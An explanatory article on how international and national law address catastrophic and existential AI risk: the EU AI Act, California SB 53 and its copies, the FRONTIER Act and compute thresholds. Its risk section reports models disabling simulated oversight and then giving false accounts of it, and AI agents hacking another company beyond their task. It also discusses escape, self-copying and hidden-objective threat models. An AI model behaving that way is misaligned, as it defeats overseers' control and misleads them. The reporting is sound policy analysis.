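# How international and national law address existential risk from AI

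## AI catastrophe and the legal instruments meant to prevent it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future prospects. In the twentieth century, the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener wrote about machines escaping human control. Governments took up the subject much later, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The chatbot made the public familiar with general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, answer scientific questions and do many other tasks. The European Union, China and some American states now have binding rules for AI. Other measures include controls on chip exports, summit declarations and company pledges. These measures differ in whom they bind and whether anyone can enforce them.

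Most rules against AI disasters address catastrophic risk, which is broader than existential risk and includes any mass death or damage on a very large scale. If a terrorist group used an AI model to design a virus that killed fifty million people, that would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. An existential disaster could happen without any deaths, for example if AI systems permanently took control of the world's armies, power grids and banks. The difference matters because law mostly improves after it fails to prevent a disaster, when courts assign blame and parliaments amend statutes. Nobody could do this after an existential disaster.

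In its 2026 report *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, the World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, defines "catastrophic and existential risks" together as widespread consequences that are difficult to reverse and may threaten humanity's long-term survival. American state statutes set their own thresholds, based on the number of deaths or the dollar value of damage.

### Six pathways to catastrophe

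The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reviews the evidence on four of the six pathways below, with guidance from over 100 experts and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It draws on work published before December 2025, so some of its findings are already dated.

Weapons misuse means using AI to build or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The fear is that a model can supply the expertise amateurs lack. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Some experts respond that a novice would still have to buy equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. By 2026, according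 to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, the UK's AI Security Institute scored the feasibility of AI-written bacteriology protocols at close to nine out of ten. All of this evidence comes from tests and studies, and an AI-assisted weapon that kills on a large scale remains a forecast.

Criminals and state-backed groups already use AI in cyberattacks. A catastrophic attack would disrupt power, water, hospitals or finance severely enough to kill very many people, and none of the known incidents has reached that scale. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues could not establish whether AI had made attacks more frequent overall, because better detection would also raise the count. They found that AI had mainly made familiar methods faster or larger in scale.

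Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. It would require the ability to undermine oversight, a propensity to use that ability, and a setting that gives the system enough access to do harm. The propensity can arise without malice, when training produces a goal slightly different from the one researchers wanted. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody could have detected the wrong goal from the agent's behaviour until the conditions changed. In other laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

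Bengio and colleagues judged that the AI systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. Five months after they published, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company, Hugging Face, to solve a problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the attack as an example of what worries researchers. People stopped the agents, so the attack counts as an incident on the pathway to loss of control, well short of its end point.

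AI systems could turn a false alarm into a war if they select targets or interpret an opponent's moves faster than officers can check them. Rivalry adds to the danger because each side may fear losing the battle if it waits for a human decision. David Krueger, who heads Evitable, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that people already delegate decisions to AI about whom to kill in war. Escalation caused by AI is still a forecast, and it has been little studied. Bengio and colleagues do not devote a chapter to it, and the World Internet Conference expressly excludes military uses.

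Another forecast risk is concentration of power, in which a government, a company or a few individuals use AI to gain a dominance that nobody else can challenge. They might do this by tampering with a model during its development, giving it a hidden objective that serves them once other people rely on it. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but Bengio and colleagues found that nobody had established whether such tampering is feasible in practice.

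The last pathway is a gradual loss of human influence, which requires no attack or rebellion. People and institutions hand over one decision after another to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer run things without it or overrule it. Studies already show small effects of this kind. In one study, clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of working with AI support. That is still far from a society losing control of its decisions, and Bengio and colleagues call the idea of such cumulative effects highly speculative.

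### How likely experts think it is

Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe run from almost nothing to near certainty. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, describes the latest survey. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 replies. Respondents gave a median chance of 10% and a mean of 18.3% that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% a year earlier. About a quarter put the chance at 25% or more, and nearly half put it below 10%.

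These figures should be read with some caution, because only one in ten of the people invited replied, and the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading companies, who publish less than they used to. The answers also date from December 2024, before the incidents of 2026. They are opinions about something that has never happened, so they can't be based on a measured frequency.

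Some prominent researchers go further than the survey by attaching a deadline. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, called a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance above 10% over the same period. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares decline to give a percentage, but claim that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die.

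Others consider such outcomes implausible. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has for years dismissed the idea of an AI takeover. Bengio and colleagues record two arguments for this view. One is that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, and the other is that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The July 2026 attack counts against the monitoring argument more than the capabilities argument because, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, OpenAI's researchers did not know about the break-in while they were running the test.

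Surveys using a broader definition of catastrophe produce higher estimates over shorter periods. NDTV Profit reports that 272 experts surveyed about mass casualties or losses above $100 billion by 2030 gave estimates of 21.5% for AI acquiring dangerous capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons development, 18% for concentration of power and 16.6% for an AI arms race. A purely financial disaster would count here, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 10% for extinction or disempowerment.

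People may not need to agree on the odds of an AI catastrophe to agree on rules. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable models. Even the older median estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe is far above the risk regulators accept in aviation or nuclear power.

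### The kinds of instrument

Governments have reached for seven kinds of instrument. What separates them is mostly what happens to someone who ignores them.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that ratify it | Protest, countermeasures by other parties, or a tribunal if the states have accepted one |
| Declaration | Nobody, in law | Political embarrassment |
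| Statute | Everyone within its scope, here mainly AI developers | Fines, court orders, sometimes damages |
| Code of practice | Companies that choose to sign | Nothing under the code itself, but the company must show in some other way that it obeys the statute behind it |
| Executive order | Government agencies, and companies only where a statute gives the order force | Correction by superiors or courts, plus the statute's penalties where one applies |
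| Export control | Sellers and re-exporters of the controlled goods | Loss of licences, fines, prosecution |
| Voluntary accord | Nobody, in law | Bad publicity |

A treaty binds companies only when a state turns it into national law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but the treaty depends on each state to ratify and apply it. A statute, such as the EU AI Act, applies to companies directly. The Act is formally a regulation, which applies in every member state without further legislation. Developers of general-purpose models may follow the EU's code of practice to demonstrate that they comply with the Act.

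Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly. In October 2023 President Biden used a Cold War statute on defence production to order developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Export controls have proved more durable, partly because they apply to physical goods. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that tightened controls on chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

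The White House accord of September 2026 is the clearest case of a voluntary instrument. The technology companies that signed it promised to monitor their own models, have a team check that monitoring, and submit to external audits and independent board-level supervision. Trump called the pledges "morally binding", but no court will enforce them. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column by a defence and technology adviser, still makes a case for soft instruments. In 2015 a group of UN experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace, and two later UN bodies, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the US, reaffirmed them in 2021. Such norms build habits of consultation and a common language. But they took a decade to negotiate, and the columnist doubts that there is that much time to negotiate norms for AI.

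### Data-protection law

Data-protection law, which protects individuals whose personal data an organisation collects, stores or uses, was binding on AI companies before any of this. The best-known example, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. At the end of March 2023, sixteen months before the EU AI Act entered into force, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there for about a month. Although the authority was concerned with privacy, accuracy and the protection of children rather than extinction, its order showed that existing law could take a leading AI model off a national market within days. Experts still tend to treat these concerns separately from extinction risk. For example, Bengio and colleagues dropped privacy from their 2026 edition to concentrate on risks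 from the most capable systems.

### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and issue the Bletchley Declaration |
| May 2024 | At the Seoul summit, leading AI companies promise to publish safety frameworks, their own rules for testing models for severe risks |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force |
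| September 2024 | The Council of Europe opens its AI treaty for signature |
| February 2025 | The third summit meets in Paris; the United States and the United Kingdom decline to sign its declaration |
| August 2025 | The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53, a statute on the most capable models, takes effect |
| 25 September 2026 | The United States announces an agreement with China on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
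| 29 September 2026 | Trump and technology companies sign the voluntary White House accord |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and President Xi Jinping meet in Shenzhen and discuss AI |

US and Chinese accounts differ on what the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to launch "no major military operation" without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the Chinese state press, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports more generally that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The September agreement is also hard to assess from outside. When Bessent outlined plans for the dialogue on 10 November, he did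 not say whether the incident channel was working yet, as VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted.

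## How laws define catastrophic risk

A developer has a legal duty to guard against an AI disaster only if the risk fits a statutory definition. The European Union adopted an open-ended definition without figures in 2024. California followed in 2025 with a definition that uses thresholds for deaths, injuries and dollar losses, and New York and Illinois have since copied it almost word for word. California's statute is in force, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would add a modified version of California's definition to federal law.

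### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", and Article 3(65) sets three conditions that a risk must all meet. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which are abilities at least equal to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they cause actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

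The market test in the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk reflects the Act's legal purpose, which is partly to improve the EU's internal market. The test probably excludes very little, since a pandemic or a long power failure would disrupt any market. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document for companies from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, omits the market test and defines systemic risk as the risk of foreseeable large-scale harm.

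The condition about capabilities excludes more. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice on safety call it the core of the definition, in a statement accompanying Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They assumed that the resulting duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. But which models count as "most advanced" changes over time. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen stays just as dangerous after better models overtake it, yet on a literal reading the risk then stops being systemic. California's legislators noticed a similar gap in their own law. They wrote in its findings that models behind the frontier might also come to pose catastrophic risks, and that the state might then need another statute.

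Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) promise to assess four risks for every model the systemic-risk rules cover. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, which broadly means using a model to distort what people believe or do. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks by listing candidates, studying their nature and sources, and deciding which ones the model poses. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the examples to consider include major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes. Where the list is unclear, signatories must read it in light of the AI Act's own definition. Following the code does not conclusively prove that a company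 has obeyed the Act.

### The American definition

California's legislature defined "catastrophic risk" by size and by cause, in the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, and it must arise from a single incident. In that incident the model must do one of three things:

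- give expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if it meets the threshold for deaths or financial damage and arises from one of the three causes. Summaries sometimes obscure this. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the threshold alongside the three causes as if any one of the four were enough. On that reading, every escape of a model would be a catastrophic risk, even if it were harmless.

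The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", and the developer must "materially contribute" to the harm by making, storing, using or releasing the model. The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model, the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model itself did not contribute materially.

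Before its amendment, New York's RAISE Act covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced this stricter test with California's wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's alert, describes the amendment as aligning the two laws more closely. The earlier test might have let a developer ignore a one-in-a-hundred chance that terrorists will misuse a model, because such misuse is foreseeable but not probable.

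A developer could still do so because the three states left the word "material" undefined. Courts might borrow from American securities law, where the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Under that approach, a small chance of an enormous disaster would be material.

Illinois used the same definition in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's law firm alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it "virtually identical" to the other two.

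All three states also define a "critical safety incident", which developers must report. The term covers any harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. Loss of control of a model and theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to its weights, the numbers it learns in training, both count if someone dies or is injured as a result. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act has a comparable term, "serious incident", for when an AI system leads to a single death, serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

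Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the proposed FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House sent it to two committees that day, the last step shown in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's figures and single-incident requirement, but adds cyber weapons to the CBRN list and replaces "expert-level" help with help that is not publicly available. It would also make loss of control a reportable incident even if nobody was harmed.

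| Element | EU AI Act (binding) | California, New York and Illinois (binding; the last two from January 2027) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | No figure; "significant impact" on the EU market | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Same figures |
| Cause | Open, if specific to the most advanced capabilities; the code of practice names four risks | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; a cyberattack or listed crime without meaningful human oversight; evading control | Non-public help with a CBRN or cyber weapon; otherwise almost the same |
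| Single event or cumulative | Either | Single incident | Single incident |
| Foreseeability | Effects that are actual or "reasonably foreseeable" | "Foreseeable and material" | "Foreseeable and material" |
| Exclusions | None in the definition itself | Information available elsewhere; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute | Same |

### Five test cases

The first case, which every definition covers, is a terrorist group that uses a model to engineer a virus and starts a pandemic. The EU definition covers it under "public health", and the code's list includes CBRN. The three states' definitions cover "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a biological weapon, while the federal bill requires only that the assistance be unavailable to the public. The developer's best defence under American law would be that the group could have learned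 the same things from published papers. That defence is weaker if the model corrected the group's mistakes in the laboratory, which a published paper cannot do.

Suppose instead that researchers with good intentions use a model to modify a virus, and it leaks. They were not making a weapon, a human supervised the work, and the model never evaded anyone's control. None of the causes listed in the American definitions applies, even if millions die. The EU definition still applies because it does not depend on anyone's purpose.

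In the second case, an AI agent copies itself out of its developer's systems and harms nobody. The agent is clearly "evading the control of its frontier developer", as the state laws put it. But their definition also requires a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars in losses, so lawyers would argue over what the copy might do next. The states' definition of an incident is narrower. Because nobody has been killed or injured, the escape counts only if the agent deceived its developer in a way that showed an increased catastrophic risk. An agent that left through an unsecured connection would not meet that test, because it deceived no one. Under the FRONTIER Act, "loss of control of such model" would be enough. In the EU, the developer should have assessed the danger beforehand as a loss-of-control risk, and recital 110 in the AI Act's explanatory preamble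 mentions models that copy themselves. However, the escape would probably not be a "serious incident", because that term requires harm that has already happened.

The third case is a thousand cyberattacks that each cost slightly more than a million dollars. The total passes a billion, but the three state laws and the federal bill require a "single incident", so they exclude the attacks unless the attacks count as one. A prosecutor might argue that they do because one model ran them all in one campaign. The statutes do not settle this. Insurers spent years in court over a similar question after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when they disputed whether two aircraft striking the World Trade Center made one occurrence or two. The state laws also cover cyberattacks only where meaningful human oversight is missing, which could exclude the attacks if human criminals directed each one. The EU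 definition requires neither one event nor an autonomous model. It refers to harm that can spread "at scale", which fits this case well, and cyber offence is on the code's list. This case is the closest of the five to present experience, since Bengio and colleagues found that AI had mostly made familiar attacks faster or larger.

A government could use AI to watch its opponents, flood the country with propaganda and stay in power indefinitely. American law does not cover this, because the model follows its user's instructions rather than evading control, and officials supervise what it does. The definition also expressly excludes the federal government's lawful activity, and a government that is entrenching itself may be able to change what is lawful. The EU definition covers the risk through "fundamental rights" and "society as a whole", and propaganda could also count as harmful manipulation.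 But the resulting duties fall on the company that made the model, which may have little influence over the government using it. American legislators could have written a broader definition. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another federal proposal, from 2025, whose definition includes scheming by AI systems and serious erosion of civil liberties and competition.

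The last case is a slow transfer of decisions to machines, as ministries, banks and hospitals come to depend on AI. The American definitions don't cover it, because people hand over the decisions willingly, with no incident and perhaps no injury. The EU's phrase "society as a whole" is broad enough to cover it, and the EU definition also includes models whose impact comes simply from their "reach". A developer could still object that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities, because ordinary models are enough to create this kind of dependence. The code's four named risks also omit gradual dependence, so each company decides whether to look for it.

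### Extinction and the threshold of fifty

None of these definitions contains the words "extinction" or "existential risk". California's legislators came closest in their findings, which name AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible sources of catastrophe. One US federal statute, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction and requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess it. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published an assessment for the department covering six hazards, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts. The statute assigns tasks to government agencies but imposes no requirements on AI developers.

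A threshold of just over fifty casualties still covers most ways that AI could cause human extinction, because any event that kills billions of people also exceeds that threshold. A regulator who wants a developer to take engineered viruses seriously doesn't have to show that anyone could use them to cause extinction. This makes the law easier to pass and apply, since people who disagree about extinction risk can still agree that fifty deaths are too many. The threshold also covers smaller accidents that might come before a larger one.

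A drawback of the low threshold is that the state definitions treat all disasters above it alike. An explosion that kills sixty people and a pandemic that kills everyone both count as catastrophic risks. The EU's rules and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, take some account of the difference. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and signatories to the code should examine greater risks more closely. Under the federal bill, the test would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both.

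Defining catastrophe by the number of casualties also excludes a bloodless takeover by AI systems. The systems would have evaded human control, but lawyers would have to classify the loss as a loss of "property". Nobody could sensibly put a price on humanity's future, and by then there might be no independent court to attempt a valuation.

### The case for legislating against unlikely disasters

One argument for writing improbable but extreme harms into law is that compensation has limits. No court could award damages after an existential disaster, and even after a smaller one a company can't pay more than it owns. So for the largest harms, any legal pressure has to come before they happen.

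The next premise is that severity can make up for low probability. If a model has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, the expected loss is 8,000,000,000 × 0.0001, or 800,000 lives. That is 16,000 times the expected loss from an accident that is certain to kill fifty. If the probability is a hundred times smaller, the expected loss is still 8,000 lives, even without counting future generations.

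Another part of the argument is that companies will not reduce such a risk enough on their own, because they keep the profits from a stronger model while most of the danger falls on other people. Governor JB Pritzker made a similar point when he signed the Illinois law, saying that the alternative was to let a few actors "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people" (Daily Herald, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*). California's legislators found that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

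Waiting for proof of an extinction risk is dangerous, because the most convincing evidence would be the extinction itself. The EU's code reflects this in its precautionary principle. Where scientific data are too thin for a full assessment, signatories agree that they should consider where current trends in adoption and research are heading. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, pairs precaution with proportionality, the principle that a burden should fit the risk. Proportionality supplies the last premise, that legislators should choose measures that impose little burden if the danger turns out to be imaginary. If all of these premises hold, legislators should act before anyone can measure the probability.

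### The resilience objection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject much of this reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. They call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) a speculative risk, by which they mean that we do not know whether its true probability is above zero. In their view, multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous harm gives a number unsupported by evidence, and the same calculation could justify almost any restriction.

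Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the restrictions could make matters worse. If governments allow only a few trusted companies to build powerful models, everyone will depend on those companies, and a single failure will spread further. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to limit the damage from a shock and recover from it. Many of the best defences are outside the model. A model can't detect fraud from a request to write a marketing email, but an email provider can detect it from other signs. Better software security and pandemic preparation would be worth having even if AI never became very dangerous.

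Defenders of the laws reply that resilience helps only if there are survivors who can recover. Vaccine factories and spare electrical transformers might stop a pandemic or a cyberattack from becoming an existential disaster, but they are of little use against AI systems that have taken lasting control of the institutions meant to lead the recovery. The lack of evidence that prevents us from showing that the risk is 5% also prevents us from showing that it is negligible, and the surveys of AI researchers at least suggest that many informed people do not think it is.

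In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents did damage before anyone outside OpenAI had adopted them, which bears on the claim about slow adoption. But people stopped them and nobody died, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect from a society with working defences. The attack makes loss of control less speculative as an event, but it shows much less about whether loss of control could become permanent.

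The two sides disagree less about the existing American statutes than one would expect from their arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which are central to SB 53. Both measures would help show how large the risk is. Their objection is much stronger against a ban or a forced pause, which would certainly cause losses and whose benefit nobody can calculate.

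The objection also applies to some extent to the definitions themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a different federal proposal, points out that experts have no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, or even cyber and CBRN capability. It compares this problem to the one officials faced under a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. After four years, they had still not settled which incidents were serious enough to report. A developer in California must already decide whether its model poses a foreseeable and material risk of evading control and killing more than fifty people, and it must largely choose its own test.

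## Which models, companies and activities the laws cover

A statute that defines catastrophic risk must also specify whose models it covers. Legislators in Europe, the United States and South Korea have mostly done this by setting a threshold for the amount of computation (or compute) that a developer used to train the model. They measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. Some statutes also set a test of company size, and the statutes differ on whether they cover a model before its developer releases it.

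### The compute threshold

The EU's systemic-risk rules cover general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (*Article 51*, official text, European Commission). A developer can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do (*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The European Commission uses a much lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

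California set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's and the same as in President Biden's revoked executive order. New York, Illinois and the proposed FRONTIER Act follow California. The FRONTIER Act's text prints the number as "10✖26", which would be 260 operations, but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the sponsors meant 10²⁶. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the number to a government decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is.

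| Instrument | Status | Training compute | Company size for the fullest duties | Who can move the compute line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Above 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | None | The Commission, up or down |
| California, New York, Illinois | Binding; the last two from January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | The state legislature |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Binding | At least 10²⁶, with further conditions | None | The government, by decree |
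| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Above 10²⁶ | Revenue and AI spending over three years | The Commerce Department, upwards only |

Outsiders can roughly estimate a model's training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, about the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 from 2024, therefore needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is well above the EU threshold but only about a third of the American one, so the developer would have systemic-risk duties in Europe but none under California's frontier law.

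Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts toward the estimate of training compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its V3 model in 2024 and trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The rule of thumb therefore gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold, although V3 competed with the leading American models of its day.

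### How the line ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP will take 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, two years later. That is far below the American threshold, and about five weeks later the amount needed falls below the EU threshold too.

Nobody knows precisely how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year, and at the upper end a tenfold reduction takes less than seven months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares several estimates towards the lower end. One, based on 231 language models built between 2012 and 2023, is that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year.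 Another, 3.22 times a year, is based on the falling price of running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for better hardware. Without such adjustments, prices for a fixed capability have fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but those figures also reflect cheaper chips and pricing decisions, so they are a poor guide to how fast a training threshold becomes outdated.

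Algorithmic progress may not have a single yearly rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models trained on similar budgets and found that the yearly gain in capability varied sixteenfold between comparisons. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the computing power saved by better algorithms depends heavily on scale. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold saving over a decade, but for very small training runs the figure could be only about 20-fold. Most of the measured gain came from one invention, the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models. A compute threshold could therefore work for years and then quickly become outdated after another such invention.

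*The Closing Window* argues that as training takes less compute, governments would have to lower their thresholds to keep covering the same dangerous capabilities. It adds that developers could eventually train such models on small clusters that nobody monitors, or even on a single consumer chip. The consumer chip is less likely, because the compute savings have been smallest for small training runs. But developers can give a small model some of a large model's abilities with little compute by training it on the large model's answers, a technique called distillation.

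Official pressure is mostly toward raising the EU threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. This makes sense if the aim is to regulate only the few companies at the frontier, because ordinary models will soon exceed 10²⁵. It makes less sense if the law is meant to cover every model that could help someone make a pathogen, since training such a model takes less computation every year. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art, but gives no formula for doing so.

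The FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official set the threshold at whatever level best covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. Those advances are a reason to lower the threshold, but the text from the U.S. House of Representatives only allows the official to raise it. In California, the Department of Technology must send the legislature any recommended changes by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

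### Reinforcement learning and run-time computation

The rule of thumb works best for models that learn by predicting text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training software strengthens the behavior that led to success. California's statute counts this computation, along with fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). The preamble to the AI Act also counts computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before release, including computation used to generate synthetic training data.

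Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts and its developer trains it on all of them. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training on them takes another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total rises from 3.6 × 10²⁵ to 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Discarding most of the attempts would reduce the compute used for training but not the compute used to generate them. An outsider who knows only how much text the model was trained on would miss the compute spent generating the discarded attempts.

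Developers can instead estimate training compute from the hardware, using a method in the European Commission's guidelines (2025) that multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies this method to every stage of training and reports 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the largest model, far below the systemic-risk threshold. That is about 2.2 times as high as the result would have been if the developers had assumed that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed throughout. For a model close to the threshold, the choice between measured and assumed chip speed could decide whether the rules apply.

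Computation used after training is a larger gap. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or tries many answers and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold regime imposes duties based on computation at run time. It suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in a model that samples repeatedly. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but a reduction of that size would put the model below every threshold in the table.

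### Revenue and spending thresholds

California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening small companies behind the frontier, so the statute reserves its main duties for a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a frontier model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Illinois uses the same two tests, as did a failed Utah bill described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

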